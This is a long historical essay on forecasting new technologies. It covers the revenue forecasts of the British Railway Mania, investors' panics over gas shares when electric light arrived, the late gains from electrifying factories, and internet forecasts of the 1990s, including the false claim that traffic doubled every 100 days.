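- Henri-Guillaume Desart, a Belgian engineer, produced what transport planners now call a gravity model, in which the traffic between two places rises with their populations and falls with the distance between them. In a common version, doubling the distance cuts the number of trips to a quarter. Each passenger then pays twice the fare, but revenue still halves, and the company has twice as much track to build.
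- Dionysius Lardner, a popular writer on science, published average journey lengths for British railways in the *Edinburgh Review* in October 1846. The overall average was 15 miles, and he concluded that "the main support is short traffic".

Some people in Britain knew of Desart's work by the middle of 1846, but they made little use of it. The *Morning Chronicle*, a London daily, gave a garbled account of it and concluded that his findings did not apply in England. James Morrison, a member of Parliament who understood better than most that railway traffic would keep growing, discussed Desart's work at a hearing that July and still supported direct lines. Peel gave his speech praising direct lines almost a year later.

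### Adding the forecasts together

Forecasts that look reasonable for each railway separately can be impossible for all of them together. In his 1846 article, Lardner calculated how much demand the railways approved by Parliament would need. Existing lines took about £3,000 a mile each year, which gave their owners a profit of about 5%. For the 9,000 approved miles to do as well, the public would have to spend £27 million a year on railway travel and freight, up from about £6 million in 1845. The number of passengers would have to rise from nearly 34 million a year to 153 million. Lardner gave this calculation about 200 words in an article of 25,000 and did not tell investors what it meant for them.

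Odlyzko makes a stricter calculation from figures that were in print at the time. The government taxed stage-coaches, so it had records of how many seats each coach offered and how far it ran. George Porter, a government statistician, used these to estimate that coach passengers travelled 358 million miles in 1834. Doubling this, as the traffic takers did, and charging two pence a mile gives just under £6 million a year. Freight, in the same proportion to passenger revenue as in 1845, adds about £3 million, so the traffic takers' own method gives about £9 million a year for the whole country. Their separate forecasts added up to about £24 million by 1850 or 1851, and the 10% dividends that investors hoped for required between £30 million and £60 million.

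Railways took £14.4 million in 1851, so the £9 million ceiling was much too low. Freight brought in more than twice what the method allowed, because the economy was growing, and passengers brought in about a quarter more. The £24 million forecast cannot be tested exactly, because only about half of the newly approved mileage was open by then. But Odlyzko estimates that, even on generous assumptions, the half that opened took at least a third less than its share of the forecast. The ceiling was still a useful warning, because a forecaster who expected nearly three times as much revenue needed to explain where it would come from.

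### The earlier boom that paid

Investors in the 1840s had good reason to discount warnings, because they had heard the same ones ten years earlier. In 1836 and 1837 Parliament approved 1,500 miles of railway when Britain had fewer than 500 miles open. *John Bull*, a London weekly, had predicted at the end of 1835 that more than half of the schemes, "perhaps two-thirds", must fail. Sir Henry Parnell, a politician who wrote on finance and road building, thought in 1838 that only a few lines would ever repay their investors. Building costs doubled, a long depression began in 1837, and shareholders had to keep paying instalments on shares that had fallen in value.

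Lardner expected the lines of the 1830s boom to take 15 to 20 years to build, but the companies finished nearly all of them within about seven. By 1845 dividends averaged 5 to 6% and were rising, and several lines paid 10%. Odlyzko (2024), in *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation*, judges that investors in the 1830s boom earned more than the market as a whole. Costs overran badly in both the 1830s and 1840s booms, so the difference in returns came from demand, which was close to the forecasts in the 1830s but not in the 1840s.

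Whether anyone could have told the two booms apart at the time depends on the kind of evidence they used, and general scepticism did not help. John Ramsay McCulloch, the best-known British economist of the day, had been predicting losses for railway shareholders since 1832, so he was wrong about the first boom and right about the second. The philosopher John Stuart Mill doubted in the 1830s that two lines out of London could both pay, but both prospered. In the 1840s he was the first subscriber to a suburban railway that could not find enough other investors to cover even its preliminary work.

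The ceiling is a better guide than the sceptics were. Reed's six lines accounted for about a sixth of the capital in British railways in 1843, and their promoters had forecast revenue of £1.05 million. If promoters of the other lines forecast revenue in the same proportion to capital, the total was about £6.3 million, below the £9 million ceiling. The schemes of the 1840s were far above it. This test is rough, and people in 1836 could not easily have run it. Porter did not publish his coach figures until 1838, and the doubling rule was then based on only two short railways. The investors of the 1830s took a large gamble and won. By 1846 much better evidence was available.

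Gareth Campbell (2012), a financial historian at Queen's University Belfast, judges the investors of the 1840s less harshly. He found that share prices reflected good short-term dividend forecasts, but that investors could not predict changes further ahead. After he allowed for short-term growth, railway shares were priced in line with those of other companies throughout the boom and the collapse. In an earlier version of this research, he concluded that a bubble did not cause the rise and fall in prices. In *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, Campbell and Turner examined investor records and classed very few of the buyers as naive. Railway insiders invested substantial sums of their own and did no better than other experienced investors.

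Odlyzko and Campbell agree that people misjudged the long run, but disagree about how much investors could have known. Campbell's price comparisons can't settle this, because a share price can match what everyone expects while the expectation is badly wrong. The insiders' results count against the idea that directors simply swindled the public, but they fit Odlyzko's view that nearly everybody shared one mistaken belief. Hindsight also weakens Odlyzko's evidence, because he searched the writing of the 1840s already knowing the outcome. The clearest warning he found was Lardner's 200 words, and a reader in 1846 had no way of knowing which of many opinions would turn out to be right.

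Unlike the other opinions, Lardner's calculation was one that readers could check. It came out more than a year after share prices had peaked, too late to help anyone who had bought in the summer of 1845. But spending on construction did not peak until 1847, when investors put in about £44 million, so shareholders still had time to cancel many of the lines. Someone could have made the same calculation from published figures in 1845, but Odlyzko found no one who had set it out in full.

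### Coaches, canals, horses and land

People also made forecasts about what railways would do to other trades. These are second-order forecasts, and their record was mixed.

In the *Quarterly Review* of March 1825, Sir John Barrow, a writer and promoter of exploration, ridiculed people who thought that railways would replace "all the canals, all the waggons, mail and stage-coaches". He thought passengers would as soon ride on a rocket as travel at eighteen miles an hour behind a steam engine. Barrow was wrong about coaches. Before the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830, 22 to 28 coaches a day ran each way between the two cities, carrying about 450 passengers in all. Almost all of these passengers moved to the railway, which was soon carrying more than 1,000 a day. The railway's own promoters had also underestimated the change. In one early prospectus they did not mention passengers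 as a source of revenue, and in another they expected only half of the coach travellers to switch.

For canals, Barrow's view held up for at least twenty years. Lardner wrote in 1846 that the canal between Liverpool and Manchester had kept much of its freight, because its boats went directly from the docks to the merchants' warehouses. To keep that freight, the canal had improved its service and cut its charges to match the railway's. It therefore earned less from each customer, so a forecast that canals would keep their traffic would have been more accurate than a forecast that they would keep their profits. Railways did not earn more from freight than from passengers until 1852.

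Forecasts that railways would reduce the number of horses were completely wrong for half a century or more. In September 1845 W. B. Adams, in the *Westminster Review*, looked forward to a time when "horse and foot transit shall be nearly extinct". Earlier, opponents of railways had worried that a fall in horse breeding would harm fox-hunting and the cavalry. Supporters also expected fewer horses but welcomed the change, because the land that fed one horse could feed eight people. Both sides saw the horse as a rival to the railway and overlooked how people and goods would get to the station. Odlyzko explains that railways increased the demand for horses, which complemented them by carrying passengers and freight to and from the trains and moving wagons around the yards.

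The numbers are clearest for the United States, where census takers counted 4.3 million horses and mules in 1840 and 27.5 million in 1910. The human population grew more than fivefold, which explains much of this increase, but the number of horses and mules per person also rose slightly, from about 0.25 to 0.30, as railways spread across the continent. Motor vehicles eventually brought Adams's prediction close to the truth.

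The best evidence of what people expected railways to do to land values is how they voted. In 1832 the House of Lords blocked the railway between London and Birmingham after noble landowners objected. The bill passed without opposition a year later. Peter Lecount, an engineer on the line, did not explain how the directors had overcome the opposition, leaving their methods "to the imagination of the reader". Railway directors commonly kept back shares to give to landowners who might object, so some objectors may have been bargaining rather than expecting a loss. If they did expect a loss, they were wrong. By the 1840s landowners had noticed that land near a railway rose in value, and most opposition in Parliament came from rival railway companies.

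One forecast made at the height of the Mania correctly identified the winners. An American commentator wrote that lawyers had so far taken "the lion's share" and would probably come out ahead of everyone else. Odlyzko points out that this forecast took no insight into railways. Every line required a parliamentary contest, lawyers earned fees from each contest whether or not the line was built, and nothing suggested that this would change.

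### Who gained most

Investors who put money into the same railways at the same time, on the same mistaken forecasts of demand, did very differently depending on what they had bought. People had hoped for dividends of 10% on ordinary shares, but the average was 1.83% in 1850 and had risen only to 3.06% by 1858. Railway bonds and preference shares, whose owners were paid before ordinary shareholders, paid about 5% in 1850 with almost no defaults, according to Odlyzko.

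Passengers and businesses that sent goods by rail gained more than any of the investors. Besides the estimate for passenger services that Kay cites, Gary Hawke estimated that British railway investment from 1830 to 1870 had a social rate of return of 15 to 20% a year. This adds the benefit to users, meaning their savings from cheaper and better transport, to the owners' profit, so it depends on assumptions about what the same journeys and deliveries would have cost without railways. Mitchell, Chambers and Crafts (2009), in *How Good Was The Profitability Of British Railways, 1870-1912?*, cite Hawke's figure and calculate profits for the following decades. For 15 large companies, profit before interest was 5.1% of the capital investors had paid in around 1872, 4.3% around 1893 and 4.5% around 1910.

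The two sets of figures cover different years, so they can only be compared roughly. If owners before 1870 also earned about 5%, users received two to three times as much as owners. The average fare also fell, from about 1.8 pence a mile in 1845 to 1.5 pence in 1848, partly because more people were travelling third class.

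## Checking what happens to the old industry: forecasts about electricity

Railways took the coaches' passengers between Liverpool and Manchester but left the canal much of its freight. Anyone who forecasts that a new technology will finish an incumbent is predicting that it will go the way of the coaches. Investors made that forecast about gas companies three times between 1877 and 1880, as some did about software companies in 2026. Four questions help to test it:

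1. How many customers will switch at the price the new product really costs?
2. Is the whole market growing, so that the incumbent can lose share and still sell more?
3. What else can the incumbent sell with the equipment and customers it already has?
4. When will the loss come, and does the share price already allow for it?

### Three panics in thirty months

In July 1877 gas shares lost a twelfth of their value on average, because a Russian engineer had found a way to run several electric lights from one battery. The Spectator reminded shareholders that some great inventions, such as the balloon, never come into practical use, and that gas companies could buy any patent that succeeded.

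The Spectator traced the October 1878 panic over Edison's announcement to a letter in The Times of 8 October, but George Gouraud, Edison's agent in London, had already reported the panic in a telegram to Edison on 7 October. Gas shareholders were getting some of their news from people with a rival product to sell. Gouraud offered to publish a letter that would make people put off buying any system until they could see Edison's.

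Gas share prices kept falling after the first week. London quotations in *Fall in Gas Shares* (1879), from New Zealand's Lyttelton Times, show that stock in the Imperial Continental company, which supplied gas to European cities, fell about 23%, from 173–178 in late August to 130–140 on 25 October. Edison may not have caused all of the fall, because the City of Glasgow Bank had failed on 2 October and frightened investors generally. Gas shares soon recovered, according to Shiman's *Explaining the Collapse of the British Electrical Supply Industry in the 1880s* (1993). They fell again, by 5 to 10%, around New Year 1880, when a Times correspondent saw Edison's lamps at work.

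Gas shares could fall by 23% even if investors expected the industry to last for decades. Suppose a gas share pays £5 a year and investors want a 5% return. The share is worth £100 if they expect the payments to last for ever. If they expect the payments to stop completely after *n* years, it is worth £100 × (1 − 1/1.05ⁿ), which is £77 when *n* is 30 and £92.50 when *n* is about 53. The prices of late October 1878 therefore made sense for someone who thought gas companies had thirty years left, and a fall of 7 or 8% made sense for someone who gave them fifty. The late October prices could also reflect a belief that there was a one-in-four chance of sudden ruin, and we cannot tell from share prices alone which view investors held.

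Gas lighting did last about that long. Gould (1946) found in *Manufactured and Natural Gas* that it had shrunk to almost nothing in the United States soon after 1919. In Britain, some homes and streets still had it after the Second World War, according to National Grid. The sellers were wrong to assume that the companies would end with it.

### Scoring The Spectator

The Spectator advised shareholders to wait and consult experts. Its articles of October 1878 and January 1880, and the short news items published with them, contain at least ten predictions that a reader can now check.

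| Date | Prediction | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1878 | Electric light may in time end "the reign of gas and paraffin" | It did, by about 1920 in the United States and after 1945 in Britain | Right, but undated |
| 1878 | The change will take "at least two years" | It took between 40 and 70 | True, but no help |
| 1878 | Electric light will not soon cost a twentieth as much as gas | It cost more than gas for years | Right |
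| 1878 | Gas companies could take much or most of the profit | Some American companies took a share; British ones mostly did not | Mostly wrong |
| 1878 and 1880 | Cheap light will bring more night work | Nobody can separate its effect from other causes | Open |
| 1880 | Edison's light will be harsh | Customers who could afford it preferred it to gas | Wrong |
| 1880 | Ships will use electric light | The Royal Navy and ocean liners were early customers | Right |
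| 1880 | Cheaper gas could sell widely as a fuel | Cooking and heating became its main uses | Right |
| 1880 | Gas may still yield a steady 5% | One London company proposed a 12% dividend in 1892 | Right, and too cautious |
| 1880 | Electric power may matter as much as electric light | Motors drove most American factory machinery by 1929 | Right |

Six out of ten is a good score, but the magazine made it easier to get by saying "may" and giving no useful dates. Luu would have refused to grade several of these predictions.

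The mistake about harsh light came from treating two kinds of lamp as one. In an arc lamp, current jumps between two carbon rods and produces a glare that suits a street or a foundry. In an incandescent lamp, such as Edison's, current heats a thin filament inside a glass bulb, and the light is gentle enough for a bedroom. The Spectator had seen arc lamps and assumed that nobody could change "the character of electric light".

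The forecast that gas companies would capture the new business was reasonable, since they had capital, customers and the right to dig up streets. Some American companies did so. The Los Angeles gas company began generating and selling electricity, according to PBS SoCal's *Making Modern L.A.*, and the San Francisco Gas Company became Pacific Gas & Electric in 1905 after decades of mergers, according to the American Oil & Gas Historical Society's *Manufactured Gas*. But *Shorting the Future* (Kennedy and Delargy, 2011), an early draft of an article published in 2020, describes how London's Gas Light and Coke Company made a feeble attempt at electric lighting and then looked for legal ways to obstruct it. In Britain, most buyers of electricity companies were town councils. Some of these, such as Birmingham's, also owned the local gasworks, so the old industry's owner sometimes ended up with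 the new one.

The forecast of more night work gave no amount or date, so it can't fairly be judged right or wrong. Farm workers had more to fear than factory workers because, according to the National Gas Museum, mills were already working through the night by gaslight.

### How gas outlived gas lighting

Gas lighting stayed cheaper than electric lighting for longer than investors expected. Shiman estimates that by the mid-1880s large American cities paid about 1 cent an hour in arc lighting for each gas lamp they replaced, when gas at $1.50 per thousand cubic feet would have cost 0.75 cents. The arc lamps gave about ten times as much light, so many cities paid more to use them on main streets and kept gas elsewhere. By 1885 New York's gas companies had lost only about 10% of their street lighting to the Brush company, the leading American maker of arc lamps. People who became used to bright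 streets also burned more gas at home. In 1883, five years after the panic, New York's seven main gas companies took in $2.17 for every thousand cubic feet and spent $1.18, so nearly half of their revenue was profit.

American gas prices fell from an average of $3.15 per thousand cubic feet in 1878 to $1.42 in 1890, but Shiman attributes this mainly to public authorities and rival gas companies. British companies had less room to cut prices because their gas already cost about 64 cents in 1883. Parliament had kept prices low by limiting the companies' dividends to 10% of capital and allowing more only when they lowered their prices.

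The market for light was also growing quickly. According to *Seven centuries of energy services*, the average person in Britain used 6,500 times as much artificial light in 2000 as in 1800, at less than a three-thousandth of the cost. In 1878 most working people were only beginning to be able to afford gas light. The coin-in-the-slot meter, which dates from the 1870s, let companies sell to them without giving credit. Kennedy and Delargy (2025), in *The False Start*, consider it the most important innovation for gas sales after 1880. Between 1890 and 1914 the number of gas customers in Britain tripled and sales doubled. The average customer therefore bought a third less, but the industry grew throughout the period when electricity was supposed to be destroying it.

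Gas companies also improved their light. The Austrian chemist Carl Auer von Welsbach invented the incandescent mantle, a small fabric sleeve that glows white when a gas flame heats it. An improved version from the early 1890s gave much better light from less gas and let gas lighting match electric lamps for some years.

Only the answer to the third of the four questions, what else the companies could sell, explains why gas survived after the mantle lost to electric light. The pipes that supplied gas for lighting could also supply it for cooking and heating. *Demons and Domesticity* (Clendinning, 1999) describes how English gas companies hired trained cookery teachers from the 1880s to persuade people to cook with gas. These "lady demons", short for lady demonstrators, lectured at exhibitions and later visited customers at home. The industry kept expanding its household market between the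 world wars, when electricity was spreading quickly.

The most complete figures are for the United States, where Gould's index of the output of manufactured gas, which companies made mostly from coal and oil, rose from 15.6 in 1899 to 100 in 1929, or 6.4% a year. By 1929 almost none of this gas was sold for lighting. The census counted more than five million gas stoves and heaters in use in 1914. Gas manufacturers did eventually lose ground, but to natural gas from wells. By 1940 natural gas companies sold nearly four times as much gas as the manufacturers. Many gasworks stopped making gas and used their existing pipes to distribute natural gas.

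### The electric companies of 1882

Investors who expected electricity to win could buy shares in it by 1882, and they did much worse than people who kept their gas shares. According to Kennedy and Delargy, thirty-nine electrical ventures raised £2.2 million in cash from the British public in 1882. By comparison, Edison raised about £370,000 before 1886. Nearly half of the British money went to the Anglo-American Brush company, which owned the rights to Brush's arc lamps outside North America, and to sixteen companies that had bought local rights from it.

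Between April and June 1882 Anglo-American Brush shares rose by about 220%, and by the end of December they had fallen 80% from their peak. The company had sold rights faster than it could supply working equipment. Its generators ran too few lamps to be cheap, and until 1884 it had no generator for the incandescent lamp it had also bought. In August 1882 the directors paid out the money from the local companies as a 100% dividend, with bonuses for themselves. Four months later they told shareholders to pay in more money to cover undisclosed bank loans.

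According to the 2011 draft, by 1914 shareholders in the 1882 companies had received, in cash and remaining securities, 43.5% of what they had put in, without allowing for three decades of lost interest. Eighteen of the 38 companies went into liquidation and paid shareholders nothing. Someone who had put £100 into each company would have spent £3,800, received £714 by 1914 and still held shares worth £24. About 40% of the money the companies raised had gone on patents and other rights, most of which soon became worthless.

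The Economist had predicted this in May 1882. It said that even if electric light had a vast future, competition between rival systems would keep shareholders from getting rich, though the people selling the patents might do better. It was right on both counts without having to judge which lamp was best.

### Whether regulation or cheap gas was to blame

British electrification then stalled, while the United States and Germany moved ahead. Many historians have blamed the Electric Lighting Act of August 1882, which let a local authority buy out an electricity company after 21 years, paying for its equipment but not its future profits. This would have discouraged some investors, but probably not as much as the companies claimed. At a discount rate of 6%, £100 due in 21 years is worth £29 today, so a company with steady profits risked losing less than a third of its value, though one with growing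 profits risked more.

Kennedy and Delargy argue that the Act did not cause the crash. Brush shares were rising fast in April 1882, when the government published a draft that would have let councils buy companies out after only seven years. The shares fell from late June, even though Parliament was making the terms more generous. Companies formed to work abroad, where the Act did not apply, failed just as badly. Between 1894 and 1914 local authorities bought 17 companies, and their shareholders earned 11.1% a year on average, weighted by investment. In Liverpool, two engineers avoided the Act by stringing their cables over the roofs, and their shareholders earned 9.3% a year.

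The 2011 draft concedes that the evidence from share prices is fragile. The 17 companies are also a favourable sample, because a council had little reason to buy an unsuccessful one. In 1888 Parliament doubled the protected period to 42 years, and many new companies followed, some of which had been waiting for the change. Kennedy and Delargy (2025) accept that the Act held back investment but deny that it was decisive.

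Cheap gas is also part of the explanation. In 1890 the United States had 235,000 arc lamps, and Britain had 700 on its streets. Shiman finds that the gap in gas prices mattered but cannot explain all of this difference. New York chose to pay three times the price of gas to light its centre, while British councils compared costs closely and usually rejected the more expensive light. Kennedy and Delargy (2020), in *Shorting the Future*, conclude that competition from gas had no perceptible effect on the launch of the industry in 1882. The findings are compatible because Shiman's is about which lamps towns chose, while Kennedy and Delargy's is about the rise and fall of the electrical companies' shares.

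In 2011 Kennedy and Delargy blamed inflated expectations and poor technology, but in the published article they stress the self-serving decisions of the Brush company's managers. Either way, an investor could have learned more from examining the quality of the equipment and the terms on which insiders held their shares than from trying to predict the future of electric light.

### Why factories gained so late

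American factories kept using steam engines for decades after the first electric motors arrived in the 1880s. By 1900 motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* Steam supplied about 80%, and by 1929 electric motors supplied about 78%, according to Devine (1983). An observer in 1900 could easily have concluded that the motor was a disappointment.

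The economist Paul David explained the delay in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove every machine through a long shaft and belts. Engineers therefore stacked the work on several floors around the engine and placed machines where the shaft could reach them. Owners who bought electric motors mostly kept this layout and used each motor to turn a shaft for a set of machines, an arrangement engineers called group drive. They saved some fuel, but the building and the order of work stayed the same.

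The large gains came with unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe what followed:

- Without heavy overhead shafts, a factory could be a light building on one floor.
- Managers could place machines in the order of the work, so that materials moved straight through.
- Workers could repair or rearrange one department without stopping the others.

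Few owners would put up a new factory while the old building was still serviceable. Electricity from central power stations also did not become much cheaper until after 1914 to 1917. The electric share of factory power then rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. In American manufacturing, output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1% a year for about thirty years before 1919. It grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

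Electricity was only part of the cause. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, after inflation, than ten years earlier, so employers had a strong reason to save labour. David and Wright argue that electrification and the rise in wages reinforced each other. In their data, the industries where electric power grew most also tended to get more output from their buildings and machines. This supports their argument but doesn't show how much of the gain electricity caused.

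A forecaster in 1890 who asked only whether motors were better than steam engines would have correctly predicted that factories would switch to motors, but a generation too early. Predicting the date required knowing how long existing factories would last and what owners would have to rebuild. Steam power also survived the switch by moving from factories to power stations, where steam turbines turned the generators.

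### Small workshops and shorter housework

People also expected the motor to change who did the manufacturing. In January 1880 The Spectator suggested that Edison's plan to supply power to "small industries, such as running sewing machines" might be the more important half of his invention. Later promoters went further and said that electric drives would revive small businesses and craft shops and reverse the concentration of work in large factories. Wengenroth (1993) explains in *How They Won the Market* that motors could hardly compete with steam on energy costs, so their supporters had to find another selling point, which is a reason to be more skeptical of their forecast.

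The American record does not show the predicted shift back to small workshops, so the forecast was mostly wrong. It was right that a workshop too small to justify a steam engine could buy a small motor and pay for current by the hour. But it did not account for large manufacturers, which could also buy small motors and put one on every machine. The productivity gains that David and Wright measured for the 1920s accompanied fast, continuous production, including Henry Ford's assembly methods. Their figures do not count workshops, so they show that big factories gained a great deal but do not prove that small firms lost.

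In *Good Housekeeping* in 1912, Edison predicted that electricity would do most of the heavy work of the home, and that the housewife would become more of a domestic engineer than a labourer. He was right that appliances would take over the heaviest jobs. But the sociologist Joann Vanek reported in *Scientific American* in 1974 that American women without paid jobs spent about 52 hours a week on housework in 1924 and about 55 in the 1960s.

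In a 2009 study of a wider group, the economist Valerie Ramey estimated that American women of prime working age did about six hours a week less unpaid work at home in 1965 than in 1900, and another twelve hours less by 2005. She estimated that men did about thirteen hours more in 2005 than in 1900. Her result differs from Vanek's partly because many more women had taken paid jobs, and employed women do less housework.

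The machines made each task quicker, but families used some of the saving to wash clothes more often and to do work that they had once paid servants or laundries to do. Edison was right that electricity would reduce drudgery, but his forecast about women's hours of housework was largely wrong for half a century. Most of the fall in hours came after that, when women's employment was rising and men were doing more at home, so appliances can explain only part of it.

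## Checking which firms survive: forecasts about the internet, 1994 to 2001

By 2000 more people used the internet than most forecasters of the mid-1990s had expected, but those forecasters had not named most of the companies that later earned the largest profits from it. Researchers collected many forecasts of both kinds soon afterwards, so we can compare them. Book and Frontani (2002), in *Forecasting the Internet*, catalogued 244 predictions, most of them published between 1993 and 1995 in newspapers and magazines. The larger archive at Elon University, where they worked, holds more than 4,000 predictions by about 1,000 people. Neither collection includes grades for the predictions, and Book and Frontani thought most of theirs were too loosely worded to measure.

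### Users, shopping and advertising

Readers can still check the predictions that gave a number and a date. The table includes two forecasts by the investment bank Morgan Stanley, as Tech Monitor reported them. The count of internet users worldwide in 2000 comes from the business news site Quartz.

| Forecast for about 2000 | Made in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Vinton Cerf: 100 million American users | 1992 | About 120 million |
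| Cerf: 300 million users | 1994 | About 361 million worldwide |
| Nicholas Negroponte: one billion users | Mid-1990s | About 361 million worldwide |
| Morgan Stanley: 152 million users | 1996–97 | About 361 million worldwide |
| Dave Chalk: 5% of retail purchases made online | 1995 | About 1% in the United States, reaching 5% in the early 2010s |
| Negroponte: more people entertained online than by the television networks | 1995 | Television was still far ahead |
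| Morgan Stanley: advertising worth $3.8 billion or more | 1996–97 | About $8 billion in the United States alone |

Cerf, an engineer who helped design the internet, made the closest forecast of the number of users. Negroponte, who ran a media laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, guessed almost three times too high, and Morgan Stanley forecast less than half the true figure. Some of this spread may come from different definitions of a user. In February 1996, *The Internet Report* (Meeker and DePuy, 1996) estimated that about 10 million people had been active users in 1995. A much later edition of Mary Meeker's report, which Crothers (2016) describes, gives 35 million for the same year.

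Forecasters did worse on what people would do online. Chalk, whom Book and Frontani call an industry expert, thought his figure for online shopping was cautious, but it was more than a decade early. Hardly anyone in their catalogue expected advertising to become important, and they found nobody who had predicted the boom in parcel delivery or the fall in companies' long-distance phone bills. The gain to parcel firms was a second-order effect that someone could have worked out from Chalk's forecast by asking how the goods would reach the buyer.

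### The companies that Morgan Stanley chose

Meeker and DePuy were analysts at Morgan Stanley, which had helped to sell shares in the browser company Netscape to the public six months earlier, so the bank stood to gain from enthusiasm for the internet. Blockworks' *Underestimating tomorrow* (2026) calls many of their adoption forecasts "laughably obvious" now, such as the forecast that e-mail addresses would become as common as phone numbers. Picking companies was harder, and they recommended five shares and advised investors to wait before buying a sixth, Netscape.

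Three of the five companies made network equipment. Meeker and DePuy compared the internet to American railways in 1865, and said they would rather own the few firms that sold ties for the track than one of the many start-ups that wanted to run the lines. Every internet access provider would need routers, which direct data between networks, and Cisco's routers made up about 80% of the internet's main network.

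| Company | Main product | What happened to an investor who bought at the end of 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Routers | Shares worth about three times as much at the end of 2002 |
| America Online (AOL) | Online service for households | Merged with Time Warner in 2001; shares worth more than five times as much at the end of 2002 |
| Intuit | Personal finance software | Shares up about 80% by the end of 2002 |
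| Cascade | Network switches | Ascend bought it in 1997, paying in shares |
| Ascend | Equipment for dial-up connections | Lucent bought it in 1999, paying in shares that lost more than 95% of their value by the end of 2002 |

The American S&P 500 share index rose by 43% over the same seven years, and three of the five shares beat it easily, even after the crash. This is a good result for a list of predicted winners, but it depended on when investors bought as well as on which companies Meeker and DePuy chose. Investors who bought Cisco at its peak, for example, lost money.

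The analysts left out the firms that sold internet access, such as UUNET, PSINet and Netcom. More than 3,000 of these firms already existed, and almost anyone could start one, so prices were likely to fall. Shares in the three had risen by an average of 73% in 1995, and Meeker and DePuy admitted that their caution might remain a mistake for some time. UUNET's shareholders soon received a generous takeover offer, but PSINet went bankrupt in 2001. The reasoning about competition was sound, but investors could not use it to predict when prices would fall.

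Meeker and DePuy also gave base rates from earlier technology companies. Of the 581 that went public between 1980 and 1994, 45% were trading below their initial price at the end of 1994, and only 16 had risen tenfold. Only 17 of the 100 largest makers of personal computer software in 1981 were still in the top 100 in 1995. Internet companies seem to have survived about as well as other young firms. In a sample of those that sought money from investors during the boom, Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2007) found that nearly half were still operating five years after they began.

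Their boldest forecast was that the internet industry as a whole might create more value for shareholders in its first 15 years, counting from 1994, than the $250 billion that the personal computer industry had created in its first 15. They were right, since Google and Amazon alone were worth about $256 billion at the end of 2009. But an investor who believed the forecast in February 1996 could not have bought shares in either company, because Amazon was still private and Google did not exist until 1998.

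Even Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, did not foresee that advertising would fund their company. In 1998 they wrote that search engines funded by advertising would be biased towards the advertisers, and they may have been right about that. Odlyzko (2008), in *Technology manias*, uses their case to show that a forecaster can be wrong and still succeed. He adds that in 2000 people widely believed that neither online search nor online advertising could make money.

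Bill Gates, the head of Microsoft, made a similar mistake about television. In 1995 he called video on demand "an obvious development" and correctly predicted that video rental shops would close, but he wrongly expected telephone and cable companies to provide the service. According to Quartz, the company that did most to change viewing habits was Netflix, which began by posting discs to customers in 1998 and started streaming in 2007. Blockbuster, a video rental chain with more than 9,000 shops at its peak, went bankrupt in 2010.

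### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

The largest losses came from a false forecast of demand. In the late 1990s people in business and government repeatedly claimed that internet traffic doubled every three months or every 100 days. Odlyzko (2010), in a message to a mailing list for network engineers, traced one route by which the claim spread. The US Department of Commerce printed it in April 1998 and credited UUNET, which sold network capacity and was then part of the telephone company WorldCom. The department had taken the claim from a paper by the software company Inktomi, which credited Mike O'Dell, a senior UUNET engineer.

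A quantity that doubles every 100 days grows by a factor of about 12.5 in a year. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, then at AT&T's research laboratories, estimated in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1999) that traffic was only about doubling each year. AT&T competed with WorldCom, so it had something to gain from a lower figure, but WorldCom published no data to support the higher one.

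The two rates give very different results within a few years. Traffic on the main American networks rose roughly eightfold, from between 2,500 and 4,000 terabytes in December 1997 to between 20,000 and 35,000 in December 2000. (A terabyte is a million million bytes.) If traffic had doubled every 100 days, it would have grown about 2,000-fold. According to Odlyzko, O'Dell said in a talk in May 2000 that traffic had grown a million-fold between 1993 and 1999, when the measured growth was between about 1,200-fold and 1,900-fold.

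The claim had been true in 1995 and 1996, when the web first became popular and traffic rose about 100-fold, or a doubling every 110 days. Growth then returned to its earlier rate of about 100% a year, but people kept quoting the faster rate. Jessica Yu, an engineer who had worked at UUNET, objected in 2010 that one company's traffic was not the same as the whole internet's. A single network can grow faster than the total by taking customers from rivals, so O'Dell's figures might have been less wrong for UUNET than for the internet as a whole.

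Several people could have spotted the problem from public statements. In early 1998 John Sidgmore, who ran WorldCom's internet business, UUNET, said that its revenue was doubling each year while the amount of data its links could carry grew tenfold. Coffman and Odlyzko pointed out that UUNET had not cut its prices to a fifth, so both statements could be true only if something unusual was happening inside the company. In March 2000 the chairman of the London Internet Exchange, where networks hand traffic to each other, said that its traffic doubled about every 100 days, but the exchange's published statistics showed that doubling took more than 200 days. Global Crossing, which was laying undersea cables, spoke of traffic doubling each year while WorldCom spoke of tenfold growth.

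Odlyzko estimates that companies spent about $150 billion in the American telecom boom, compared with $10–20 billion in the boom in internet start-ups. About $100 billion went into long-distance optical fibre, and he judges this money wasted. As in the Railway Mania, the builders lacked customers. Coffman and Odlyzko say in *Growth of the Internet* that the crash came when investors realised that the capacity in place and under construction greatly exceeded traffic.

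Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, and WorldCom followed in July with what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. WorldCom had hidden its losses by recording everyday costs as investments, which delayed its collapse.

### Who used the cheap fibre

The buyers of the failed networks paid far less than the builders had. In 2004 the Indian company VSNL agreed to pay $130 million for an undersea network that had cost the American firm Tyco more than $2 billion. Other firms gained from cheaper links without having to pay the original cost of the cables. They included Indian companies that did software and call-centre work for American clients, and firms that sent video to households. Google was buying unused fibre by the middle of the 2000s, YouTube opened in 2005, and Netflix began streaming in 2007.

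Writers disagree about how much good the overbuilding did. In *railway.com*, written for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, Miller (2003) argues that consumers gained because it led to denser networks and lower prices. Odlyzko sees only some indirect benefits, and neither argument shows a gain for the original shareholders. Odlyzko's case is strongest for fibre that sat unused for years while better equipment raised the capacity of the strands already in service, and Miller's for cables that new owners could run cheaply.

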